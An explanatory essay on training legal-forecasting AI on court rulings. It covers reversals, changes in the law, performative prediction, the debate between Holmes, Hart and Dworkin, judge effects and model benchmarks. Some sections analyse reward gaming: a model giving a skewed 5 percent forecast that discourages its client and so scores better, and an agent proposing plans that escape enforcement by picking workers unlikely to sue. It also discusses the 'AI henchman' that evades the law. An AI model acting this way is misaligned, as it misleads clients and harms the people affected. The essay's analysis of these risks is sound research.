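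The trainers can learn S_w and S_l only from a set of older disputes that have all ended. If a court hires more judges or a new rule speeds up one kind of claim, the old delays no longer apply. Some open cases will also settle, so the model needs to treat settlement as a separate outcome.

Trainers can use interim rulings to label cases before the final rulings arrive. If older cases show that companies eventually win 30 percent of the suits that survive a motion to dismiss, trainers can give each new surviving suit a provisional label of 0.30. A forecast of 0.30 gets the best Brier score against this label, as it would on average against the final rulings. But because every surviving suit gets the same label, the model can't learn from these labels to tell strong suits from weak ones.

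A preliminary injunction is more informative. This is an order made before trial, such as one requiring the company to stop using its contracts for now. A federal judge generally grants one only if the side asking for it is likely to win, so trainers may get a judge's view of the merits within months, though the judge forms that view before seeing most of the evidence.

### When a higher court disagrees

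In the year to September 2025, federal appeals courts reversed the trial court in 11.5 percent of the private civil cases they decided on the merits, excluding prisoners' cases, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*. They reversed the agency in 6.2 percent of appeals from federal agencies. Both figures understate how often an appeal changes a decision, because U.S. Courts counts partial reversals as affirmances.

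Reversals change few labels. Many appeals end without a decision on the merits, so outright reversals made up only about 6 percent of all private civil appeals that ended that year. If the losing side appealed a fifth of the trial courts' rulings, about 12 labels in 1,000 would eventually flip. The Supreme Court has reversed 71.4 percent of the decisions it reviewed since 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, but it reviews too few to change the total much. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) notes that the appeals courts therefore often have the final say on federal law in their own regions.

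Those 12 labels matter disproportionately because reversals are more likely where the law is unsettled, which is where a company most needs advice. Reversals also create precedent. If an appeals court rejects the test that trial judges have used for contractors, hundreds of earlier rulings based on that test become poor guides, even though nobody appealed them.

Some reversals don't show whether the trial court misread the law. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reversed 153 of the 176 criminal cases it decided that year, probably because presidential pardons for the 2021 attack on the Capitol had made the convictions moot. A model penalized for predicting those convictions would learn that the law favored the defendants.

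A reward is hard to correct after an appeal reverses the ruling behind it. The software has already used the reward to change the model's weights, and later training has built on those changes, so it can't subtract the mistake. If trainers add the case again with the new label, training on both labels will move the model's prediction towards 50 percent. They would have to go back to a version of the model from before the error, or leave the error's effects in place and use only the new label from then on.

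An easier approach is to avoid the need for corrections by asking two separate questions, "Will the trial court find that the drivers are contractors?" and "Will that be the result once all appeals are over?" The label for the first question stays correct whatever happens later. For the second, trainers can usually treat a ruling in a private federal suit as final if nobody appeals within 30 days. If the company has won and the drivers appeal, trainers can use a provisional label of 0.94, because 6 percent of appeals end in reversal.

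### When the law changes

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Suppose the statute governing the drivers' status was ambiguous, and the responsible agency had reasonably interpreted it to mean they were contractors. In 2022, an AI might have given the company an 80 percent chance of winning. In 2025, the judge, who no longer had to accept the agency's interpretation, ruled that the drivers were employees. The label is 0, and the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64.

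Whether that score is fair depends on what the trainers asked. If they asked how the court would rule in the end, the forecast should have allowed for a change in the law. *Chevron* had prominent critics on the Supreme Court, which agreed in May 2023 to hear *Loper Bright*. If the company's chance was 80 percent under *Chevron* and 40 percent without it, and *Chevron* had a 30 percent chance of falling before judgment, the right forecast was

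0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68

A company that plans to use its contracts for years wants this number because a court will judge them under whatever law applies when it rules. American courts usually apply a new statute only to later conduct, but they generally apply a new judicial interpretation to every case still open.

If the trainers instead asked how a court would rule under the law of 2022, the later judgment can't show whether the AI was right, and an assessment that was correct when the AI made it shouldn't count as wrong. The trainers should leave out every case that *Loper Bright* could have affected, including those the company won. If they left out only the surprising losses, they would bring back the optimism that training on rulings was meant to correct. Even leaving out every affected case introduces some bias. Slow cases are more likely to still be open when the law changes,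 so the remaining cases would be mostly quick ones, with the bias that comes with early labels.

Deleting every ruling from before 2024 would discard useful labels. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that earlier decisions based on *Chevron* would generally stand as precedent, so a 1995 decision upholding a particular regulation is still a good label for that regulation. But a model trained on many such decisions may learn that agencies usually win when a statute is ambiguous, which is no longer true in new disputes.

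Knowing which law is in force is a separate skill, and *Sycophants in the Courtroom* measures part of it. Its benchmark has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts in which one act changes the effect of the other, for example by repealing it, extending it or making it obsolete. Models answered from memory, then with the real documents, and then with documents in which the researchers had altered details such as dates or the scope of a rule. The prompt allowed the models to disregard anything that looked misleading.

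| Model | From memory | With real documents | With altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25 percent. The altered documents lowered all three models' scores below that. Gemini's accuracy on acts that repeal others only by implication fell from 98.8 to 4.7 percent.

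The paper concludes that current models lack the logic to tell whether a provision is still in force. That fits Llama-3.1 8B, which got only 62.1 percent of the questions about implied repeal right when given the real documents, but not Gemini, which got nearly all of them right. Gemini's weaknesses were its memory and its tendency to accept whatever it was given, though a convincing forgery of an official text might also mislead a human lawyer. The questions cover only legislation, so they don't show how well a model would detect that a court had overruled a precedent. Still, the results suggest that trainers should include the law in force in each question rather than rely on the model's memory.

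### When the advice changes the ruling

People act on the AI's advice, so it can also change the rulings used to train the AI. A company that hears it has a 35 percent chance of winning may settle, and then no court will rule. It may rewrite its contracts so that drivers choose their own hours, and then the court will rule on a different arrangement. It may require disputes to go to an arbitrator or to a court where its chances are better. A driver may sue after an encouraging forecast or give up after a discouraging one.

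*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Sometimes the whole purpose of a forecast is to change what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. Likewise, when an AI tells a company that its plan is probably unlawful, the best result is that the company drops the plan. The trainers then have no ruling to use as a label for that good advice, and the rulings they do get come disproportionately from companies that ignored such advice.

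Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee that honesty earns the best average score when forecasts are performative, meaning that they can affect the event they predict. The usual proof assumes that they can't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The average Brier score includes a penalty for uncertainty, q(1 − q), where q is the true chance of the event. A forecaster that can change q can therefore improve its score by making the result more certain.

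Suppose a company that expects to lose spends less on its defense, so that its chance of winning depends on p, the forecast it receives:

q = 0.21 + 0.4p

Every 10-point drop in the forecast then lowers the chance of the predicted outcome by 4 points. The only accurate forecast is 35 percent, because 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.35, but that forecast doesn't get the best score.

| Forecast given to the company | Chance of winning after the forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
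|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.2095 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2275 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.3220 |

The best-scoring forecast is 5 percent. It is 18 percentage points too low, but it discourages the company so much that the result becomes easier to predict. A model could learn to give such forecasts because they earned higher rewards, even if it had no view about delivery companies.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme, such as 0 or 100 percent. In the paper's simulations with a rule equivalent to the Brier score, errors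 of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. These were toy examples, and nobody appears to have measured how strongly legal forecasts affect rulings.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast has only a limited influence on a yes-or-no event, a suitable scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to the accurate one as the trainers like. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also proposes rules that remove the incentive to manipulate such events. But Oesterheld and colleagues find that their method is impossible with three or more outcomes. This limits its use in legal training, where the court may uphold the drivers' contractor status, reject it or never decide.

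Sometimes any of several different forecasts would prove accurate. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts how likely customers are to rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Because readers act on the prediction, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove accurate. Drivers' claims could work the same way. If most lawyers in a city use an adviser that gives these claims a 10 percent chance, good lawyers may turn them down, and badly argued claims may then lose nine times in ten. A forecast of 90 percent might have attracted better lawyers and also proved accurate. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test couldn't reveal that the adviser had helped to decide who won. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape events while no feasible test can tell its forecasts from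 the truth.

### Whether training would reward steering

Whether a model learns to steer cases depends on how the trainers use the rulings. If they give each forecast to a different client and reward the ones that score well, they reward steering. The group method described earlier mostly avoids this because it scores several forecasts against the same ruling. If the client saw only one of the forecasts, or none, the others can't have affected the case, so they can score higher only by being closer to the ruling.

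Developers could bring back the incentive by comparing whole models. If one adviser tells companies 5 percent and another tells similar companies 35 percent, the first will have the better Brier score in the example. A developer who keeps the adviser with the better score will therefore keep the one that discourages its clients.

Ordinary retraining, in which developers repeatedly train a model on the outcomes that followed its last set of predictions, is safer. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the predictions don't affect the outcomes too strongly, the model settles at a point where further retraining wouldn't change it, which they call performative stability. Suppose the adviser starts by telling companies they have an 80 percent chance of winning. They win 53 percent of the time, so the trainers correct the forecast to 53. Companies then win 42 percent of the time, then 38, and the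 forecasts approach 35 percent, where the forecast matches the win rate.

But each round needs new rulings. If each round took as long as the median case takes to reach trial, three rounds would last more than eight years, and the law would probably change in that time.

### Repeat litigants and the cases nobody brings

A company with two hundred drivers cares about the next case as well as this one. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) argued that organizations that are often in court can settle the cases likely to set a bad precedent for them and fight the ones likely to set a good one. A driver with a single claim has no reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of future drivers. Galanter expected precedents to favor the organizations over time.

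This kind of selection distorts the law as well as the sample. Suppose the delivery company settles with a driver whose hours it set and goes to court against one who often turned down shifts. It wins, and an appeals court holds that drivers who can refuse work are contractors. The law has now moved in the company's favor, so future drivers have weaker claims, and a model trained on that precedent will forecast their cases correctly.

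AI forecasts can make this strategy easier to carry out. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) describes software that Walmart developed with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the technology company LegalMation. The software reportedly predicts the result and cost of going to court over common disputes, such as employment claims and customers' falls. Walmart can then settle strong claims quickly and fight weak ones, which Engstrom calls the "litigation of losers". This could reduce compensation for strong claims, because judges in many states decide whether an award is reasonable by comparing it with earlier awards, which would then come mostly from weak claims.

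The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Engstrom reports that plaintiffs won 70 percent of the federal civil cases that reached judgment in 1985 and around 40 percent or less in recent decades. Prediction software can't explain much of that fall, and Engstrom also points to changes in the kinds of cases filed, in the law, and in the attitudes of judges and juries. Drivers' lawyers can use forecasts too, though a company that has settled thousands of claims can train its software on confidential settlements that its opponents never see.

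Forecasts can also keep new kinds of claim out of court. In *Elisa B. v. Superior Court* (2005), a woman asked for child support from her former partner, another woman, for twins she had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The California statute referred to a mother and a father, and no earlier ruling had settled the question. The California Supreme Court reasoned from cases about other unusual families, including fathers with no biological link to the child, and held that the former partner had to pay.

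A model trained on earlier rulings would probably have rated this claim unlikely to succeed. If the woman's lawyer had relied on that forecast and turned her away, the court would never have made the ruling that proved the forecast wrong. The same could happen to a driver with a new argument about how an app controls working hours. If every lawyer consults similar models, nobody may bring the claim. The model's mistake then goes uncorrected, and courts get fewer chances to develop the law.

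Better forecasts might also help novel claims. A law firm that can identify its safe cases more reliably can afford to take a risky one. Government lawyers and lawyers who bring test cases for a cause may go ahead despite a low forecast. No published study appears to have measured which effect is stronger. A model could reduce the harm by reporting when it has few similar cases to draw on, so that a lawyer doesn't mistake a lack of precedent for a weak claim.

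### Training on rulings the model could not affect

Trainers can address the worry about steering by using only rulings that courts issued before the model advised anyone. No forecast can change a ruling that already exists, so the proper scoring rule again guarantees that honest forecasts get the best expected score, and the model gains nothing by discouraging the company.

This removes the model's incentive to influence rulings, but advice from earlier systems can still affect the rulings it learns from. A 2026 ruling, for example, may come from a case that a company chose to fight because an older AI recommended it. The new model can't be rewarded for that choice, but it will learn from the resulting precedents.

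Using only rulings that predate the model's first advice makes the training data out of date. The rulings must also be newer than the model's pre-training text, or the model may have memorized them. If that text ends in January 2026 and the trainers stop collecting rulings in October, they have nine months of rulings to work with. Half of the appeal decisions among them will concern suits that began almost three years earlier or more, over contracts that are older still. When a company consults the model in late 2027, much of what the model learned about drivers will come from arrangements about five years old. A model trained in the month after *Loper Bright* would have had almost no rulings made under the new approach.

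Trainers could get more recent labels by having the model forecast the outcomes of live disputes and keeping the forecasts secret until the court rules, so that they can't affect the result. The trainers could publish a digital fingerprint of each forecast before the ruling, which would let them prove later that they hadn't altered it without revealing its content in advance. They would still have to wait for the rulings, and they couldn't use this method with the model's real clients, who want to hear the answer.

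Trainers could also use old rulings to teach the model how to weigh facts and legal authorities, and supply the current law as documents whenever the model gives advice. The European Union benchmark supports this approach but also shows the danger of altered or outdated documents. Some training questions should therefore include a repealed statute or an overruled case among the documents, so that a model that relies on it forecasts the ruling less accurately and scores lower.

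## Whether predicting courts captures what the law requires

Even if every ruling came promptly and survived appeal, a model trained on rulings would learn only what courts do. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that was all a lawyer needed to know. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this view left out an essential use of law, which is to help people decide how to behave. Their disagreement matters to the delivery company because its AI may have to judge whether the driver contracts are lawful, and predicting that a court would uphold them may not settle the question.

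### Holmes and the bad man

Holmes set out his view in "The Path of the Law", an 1897 lecture to law students. He argued that people pay lawyers to tell them when courts will use the power of the state against them. He therefore called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make you suffer if you do or fail to do certain things. He advised the students to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about the material consequences. Such a man has as much reason as anyone to avoid prison and damages, so he wants an accurate prediction of what courts will do.

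Holmes hoped to stop lawyers from confusing legal duties with moral ones. In his account, the legal duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. Economists later developed a theory of efficient breach, in which a company should break a contract if it can cover the other side's loss and still be better off. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions by five AI systems facing this choice. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Because the scenario already assumed that damages could fully compensate the other side, the models disagreed about whether what a court would do was all that mattered, rather than about what it would do.

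Holmes used the bad man as a teaching device and didn't recommend living like him, but an AI agent could adopt the bad man's reasoning as a policy. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. They note that on one reading of Holmes, the henchman is worse than the bad man, who breaks the contract but pays what he owes, because the henchman would also obstruct efforts to collect.

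### Hart's objections

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart pointed out that a judge deciding a case isn't predicting her own ruling. A forecast of her answer wouldn't help her decide whether the drivers are employees. She needs a reason, and she looks for it in the statute and the precedents. A trial judge could try to predict the appeals court instead, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict.

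Hart also used a game to explain how an official can have the last word and still be wrong. Suppose players who have been keeping score themselves appoint an official scorer whose decisions are final. The scorer can still make mistakes, because his job is to apply the scoring rule and the players can see when he misapplies it. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", where the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so players can only predict his choices. Training on court rulings treats every dispute like this second game, because a label of 1 records that the company won but not whether the law supported that result.

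His other main objection concerns people who never go to court. Someone who watched a road junction for long enough could predict that cars stop when the light turns red, without knowing that any rule exists. For the drivers, the red light is a reason to stop and to criticize anyone who doesn't. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. People who hold it use the rule as a standard for their own conduct and other people's, whether or not they think it morally good. He asked why a theory of law should start from the bad man when it could start from the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what that is. A delivery company that sincerely wants to classify its drivers correctly is in the puzzled man's position, and a prediction that it would probably win in court doesn't tell it what the law requires.

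### Dworkin and the best interpretation

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who succeeded Hart at Oxford, moved further from prediction. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that the law on a question is whatever follows from the best interpretation of a community's statutes and past decisions. A good interpretation has to fit most of that record and give it the best possible moral justification.

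One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court had to decide whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers. The majority refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong, while the dissent would have applied the text as written. Both sides had read the same statute and precedents, but they disagreed about what the law was. Correctly predicting the vote would not have shown which side had read the law correctly.

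Dworkin's view also allows a lawyer to treat some past rulings as mistakes, as long as the interpretation still fits enough of the others. And it allows the law to require something no court has yet ordered. In the California child support case, Dworkin could argue that the former partner owed support before the court ruled.

### The case for prediction

Hart's point about the judge doesn't apply to the AI, which is advising the company rather than deciding the case. The company must choose its contracts now and a court may judge them later, so it needs a forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the prediction theory faces serious criticism as an account of what law is, but note that people may still be justified in using predictions to decide how to act when the law is unclear.

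Predicting judges also takes more understanding than predicting traffic. Most judges try to follow the law, so a forecaster has to work out where the statute and the precedents would lead someone who takes them seriously. How close the forecast comes to the law then depends on how reliably courts apply it. Let ℓ be the probability that the law, correctly applied, favors the company, and let c be the share of cases in which courts apply it correctly. If their mistakes are equally common in both directions, the company's chance of winning is

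q = cℓ + (1 − c)(1 − ℓ)

Suppose a careful lawyer would put ℓ, the probability that the law favors the company, at 0.20. If courts are right 95 percent of the time (c = 0.95), the company wins with probability 0.23, and for most purposes the forecast is as good as a legal opinion. If they are right 75 percent of the time, it wins with probability 0.35. If c were 0.50, the company would have an even chance whatever the law was, and rulings would contain no information about the law. Much of the dispute over prediction therefore depends on how often courts are right, which is hard to measure because someone other than the courts has to establish which rulings were correct.

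### Three questions about the same contracts

A developer who rewards a model for "getting the law right" might be training it to answer any of three questions. The table shows example answers for the delivery company.

| Question | Answer | What would score it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the company get away with these contracts? | 93.5% | Whether anybody makes it pay |
| Would the judge assigned to the case uphold them? | 60% | That judge's ruling |
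| Should a competent court uphold them? | 20% | A correct reading of the law |

The 93.5 percent figure holds if one company in ten ever faces a claim that a court decides, and companies lose 65 percent of these claims. A company's chance of losing is then 0.10 × 0.65 = 6.5 percent. The 60 percent figure holds if the case has gone to a judge who sides with companies unusually often.

Rewarding a model for predicting enforcement teaches it to treat undetected violations as lawful. Suppose the company hires only drivers who badly need the work and are afraid to complain. The share of such companies that face a decided claim falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the chance of getting away with the contracts rises to 98.7 percent, though the contracts are no more lawful than before. A model that proposes plans and earns a reward whenever nobody makes the company pay would learn to propose this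 one. Even a model that only forecasts would cause trouble if an agent could go ahead whenever the forecast chance of getting away with a plan exceeded 95 percent, because the agent could pass that test by choosing people who won't sue.

No supporter of outcome rewards wants this, but a developer could cause it unintentionally by labeling conduct lawful whenever no court or agency acted within two years, since that label is easy to apply.

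Enforcement is still useful information, though. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion of what happens when software obeys every rule automatically. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and rules that officials rarely enforce could begin to restrict people in ways legislators never intended. The delivery company might reasonably want to know that nobody has enforced a record-keeping rule for decades. The AI can tell the company this without calling a breach of the rule lawful.

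The assigned judge's likely ruling matters once a suit has begun and the company must decide whether to settle. Before that, the company usually can't know which judge it will get. An agent instructed to act lawfully needs to know how a competent court should rule, and no event provides a label for that. A ruling is evidence of how a competent court should rule, and the strength of that evidence depends on c.

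### How much depends on the judge

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested whether the judge's identity helps predict rulings in French appeals over where children live after their parents separate. Zambrano chose this field because the law gives judges a lot of freedom. The Civil Code allows a child to live with either parent or alternate between them, and it lists factors to consider without ranking or weighting them.

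A language model extracted facts from each judgment, such as what the parents had asked for, what the child wanted, and whether either parent had a history of abuse. Zambrano then trained a separate predictor for each of 13 presiding judges, using between 308 and 824 of that judge's rulings, and a general predictor on 11,975 rulings by other judges. If all judges applied the law alike, the general predictor should have scored much higher because it had so much more data. Its F1 score was 82.63 percent, while the best single-judge predictor reached 92.85 percent. The patterns learned from one judge's rulings didn't carry over to other judges.

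These scores probably overstate the difference. The higher figure is the best of many, and a fifth of one judge's rulings is a test set of only about 60 to 165 rulings. The extracted facts include each parent's fitness, which the judge assessed while writing the judgment, so a predictor may have learned how a particular judge justifies decisions. Most of the judges also sat in one city, so their predictors could pick up differences between local families.

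Comparing judges in the same city removes some of that last problem. One judge in Lyon placed 17.8 percent of children with their fathers and 7 percent in shared care, while another placed 23.2 percent with fathers and 11.6 percent in shared care. Their periods on the court overlapped only partly, and they were not assigned the same cases. The evidence supports a judge effect in custody appeals, but is little guide to its size in other kinds of cases. In the American civil suits that Lera and colleagues studied, details about judges improved forecasts comparatively little. Contractor status depends on a more structured test than custody does, so the effect for the drivers would probably be smaller too.

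### The same case for judges and for GPT-5

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 U.S. federal judges the same simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the available precedent, which was weak, supported the conviction. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges affirmed the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than sympathy for the defendant. When Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, the precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not.

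A second experiment used a more technical question with a correct answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges realistic papers about a car accident and 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The accident happened in one of the two states and both parties lived in the other, so the rule and the standard led to different answers. As in the earlier experiment, Klerman and Spamann varied which party deserved more sympathy.

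They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a summary for a legal blog, published by Lutzi (2023) as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*, they add that judges in the South Dakota group tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. Judges in both groups also showed some bias towards the plaintiff.

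Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case. The judges had followed it in 52 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

Rewarding GPT-5 for matching those judges would have made it worse at following the law. Suppose that 70 percent of judges apply the law of the state where the accident happened, whichever court they sit in. The table shows the average Brier scores of two models that forecast whether a judge will do so.

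| Model | Wyoming | South Dakota | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that judges will follow the law | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Says 70 percent in both states | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The second model scores much better by ignoring the difference between the two states' laws. Anyone who tested it only in Wyoming would think it applied that state's law, because the answer it favors is correct there.

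Real courts surely do better than 52 percent. Judges have briefs from both sides and clerks to check technical questions, and they know that an appeals court may read what they write. The experiment had only 61 judges, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, since the original study had been public for years and could have been in its training text. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that c is close to 1 on technical questions, but it can't be used to estimate c for ordinary litigation.

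### Mistakes or discretion

Whether copying judges is harmful depends on why they depart from the law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran count every departure as an error but accept that this may be unfair when the law is a standard, which gives the judge some discretion. South Dakota uses a standard, so a judge there who weighed the facts and applied the law of the state where the accident happened might have had a defensible reason. A Wyoming judge who applied the other state's law had much less discretion, since Wyoming's rule depends only on where the accident happened.

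For the car accident, the results look more like error than discretion. If judges were bending the law to do justice, they would presumably have bent it further for a sympathetic party, but the experiment detected no such effect. Their use of the older rule in a state that had abandoned it looks like habit, and their preference for plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard is hard to defend as a reading of either.

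The war crimes case is less clear. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner suggested that the AI's strict rule-following may be a weakness. He observed that law students also apply rules rigidly and that few people would want them as judges. An experienced judge may notice when a rule produces a result that its makers would have rejected. But the defendant's personal qualities had no legal bearing on that appeal, and a system that lets them change the outcome treats legally similar cases differently.

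If judges side with drivers who have worked for a company for ten years, they may be recognizing economic dependence, which can be relevant to employee status, or they may just feel sorry for the drivers. A model rewarded for matching rulings will learn to predict that these drivers win in either case. Trainers would need a legal argument to decide which explanation is right, and more rulings of the same kind wouldn't provide one.

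### Whose reading an AI agent should follow

An agent that can't simply copy judges might rely on its own reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues, who want the law to require that AI agents in high-stakes roles refuse illegal orders, warn that an agent's own analysis could lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions, and that agents that acted on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. For example, if the delivery company's agent decided that every contractor agreement in the country was void, it would stop paying the company's plumber, even if its legal argument was brilliant.

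O'Keefe and colleagues find it more intuitively appealing for an agent to follow its prediction of how a court would decide. This ties the agent to an institution that people already accept to settle legal disputes. However, they identify two problems with this approach.

Some rules never reach a court. These include many legal limits on the U.S. executive branch, which its own lawyers interpret. An agent working for the government would have no rulings to predict, but the limits would still bind the officials it served. If it assumed that an action was lawful because no court would ever review it, it would be reasoning like the henchman.

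The other problem is whether the agent's predictions may take into account its own influence on the court. A company's chance of winning goes up if it bribes the judge, hides evidence or persuades witnesses to lie, but that doesn't make the conduct at issue any more lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI's predictions should be subject to limits like those on the "Erie guess", which a federal court makes when it must apply state law that the state's courts haven't settled. The federal judges predict how the state's highest court would rule, but they couldn't properly base that prediction on its swing judge taking bribes.

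Instructions can limit what an agent considers in this way, but flawed training labels are harder to find and remove. If a company wins because it destroyed the records of how its app controlled drivers, the ruling enters the data as an ordinary win. If the concealment succeeded, trainers can't tell that they should exclude the case. A model may then learn that companies with few records tend to win, which helps it predict rulings but is a very poor reason to think the contracts are lawful.

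O'Keefe and colleagues write that predicting judgments is a crucial task for law-following AI agents but isn't enough, because legal systems also depend on explanations. Their report summarizes discussions among more than forty scholars at a 2025 workshop and doesn't claim a consensus. They also ask whether an agent should be a textualist, who follows the ordinary meaning of a law's words, or a purposivist, who considers what the law was meant to achieve. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to follow legal methods as well as rules, so a developer can't avoid choosing an interpretive method by specifying only which laws apply.

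Predicting a ruling seems to leave the choice of how to read the law to the judges, but it combines their conflicting readings into one probability. Suppose that six judges in ten read the employment statute literally and would uphold the contracts, while the other four look to its purpose and would strike them down. The best forecast is a 60 percent chance that the contracts are upheld, although all ten judges think the answer is clear. An agent that treated anything above 50 percent as lawful would adopt the literal reading because more judges held it, and would switch if a few of them were replaced by judges who look to purpose.

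### Hiding the judge and averaging over judges

Developers could try to make rulings a better guide to the law by removing what is personal to each judge. The simplest way is to hide the judge's name during training. Suppose three judges share the contractor cases equally, and companies like this one win before them with probabilities of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.10. A model trained with the names will learn all three probabilities, while one trained without them will learn the average, 0.35, which is also the right forecast for a company that hasn't yet been sued. Hiding the names worsens the average Brier score from about 0.18 to 0.23, so developers who compare models on accuracy alone will be tempted to put them back.

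French law discourages that temptation by making it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyze or predict their decisions, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Zambrano therefore had to replace the names with dictionary words. But a model may still recognize a judge from the court, the date and the style of the text. Hiding the name also doesn't change the rulings, so the generous judge's decisions still count toward the average.

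An ordinary average also gives the most weight to the busiest judges. In Zambrano's data, 13 presiding judges accounted for 37 percent of the cases. Trainers can correct this by giving every judge the same weight, or by asking several judges to decide the same file, as in the experiments.

Either kind of average cancels out mistakes only if judges tend to make different ones. If nine judges decide independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, a majority will be right 73 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority will be right 27 percent of the time, so asking more judges makes the answer worse. The South Dakota standard may be an example, since the judges who had to apply it tended to depart from it in the same way. For the drivers, averaging would remove the influence of one eccentric judge but strengthen an error that most judges in the district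 share.

### Giving higher courts more weight

Trainers could give an appeals court's ruling more weight than a trial court's, and give the highest court's ruling the most weight. Higher courts' rulings bind the courts below, so they can correct a mistake that many trial judges share. In Wyoming and South Dakota, for instance, the state supreme courts decide which approach to choice of law their trial judges should use.

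There are far fewer of these rulings, and they come from an unusual set of disputes. Many are also weaker evidence than they appear. Appeals courts generally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and they uphold many decisions that fall within the range of reasonable choices. When an appeals court affirms a ruling that the drivers were contractors, it may mean only that the trial judge was entitled to reach that view, and the same court might have affirmed the opposite ruling. Trainers should therefore record whether the appeals court decided the legal question itself or deferred to the trial judge.

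Hart's objection applies most strongly to the highest courts. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the U.S. Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final". Giving its rulings extra weight brings the model closer to the court whose decision counts, but that court can still misapply the law. Courts acknowledge such errors whenever they overrule a precedent as wrongly decided.

### Scoring the reasons

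A reward could also depend on the reasons a court gives, so that a model gets little reward for reaching the right result on the wrong ground. Process rewards helped models predict results in the Korean experiment, but here their purpose would be to limit the model to reasons the law allows.

In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the defendant's characteristics had a large effect on judges' decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and other legal and policy considerations, and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. This is a serious obstacle because a model trained on both the rulings and the reasons could learn to favor the sympathetic party and justify its decision with precedent. That bias would be harder to detect than if the model openly based its predictions on sympathy.

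The workshop report notes that judicial opinions often deliberately omit parts of the reasoning. Posner calls the gap between how judges decide and how they publicly justify their decisions the "paradox of the official story". This gap makes opinions poor data for forecasting rulings, but it may be an advantage when teaching a model what the law requires, because opinions give the reasons that judges are willing to defend in public. GPT-5 presumably learned much of its strictness from such texts.

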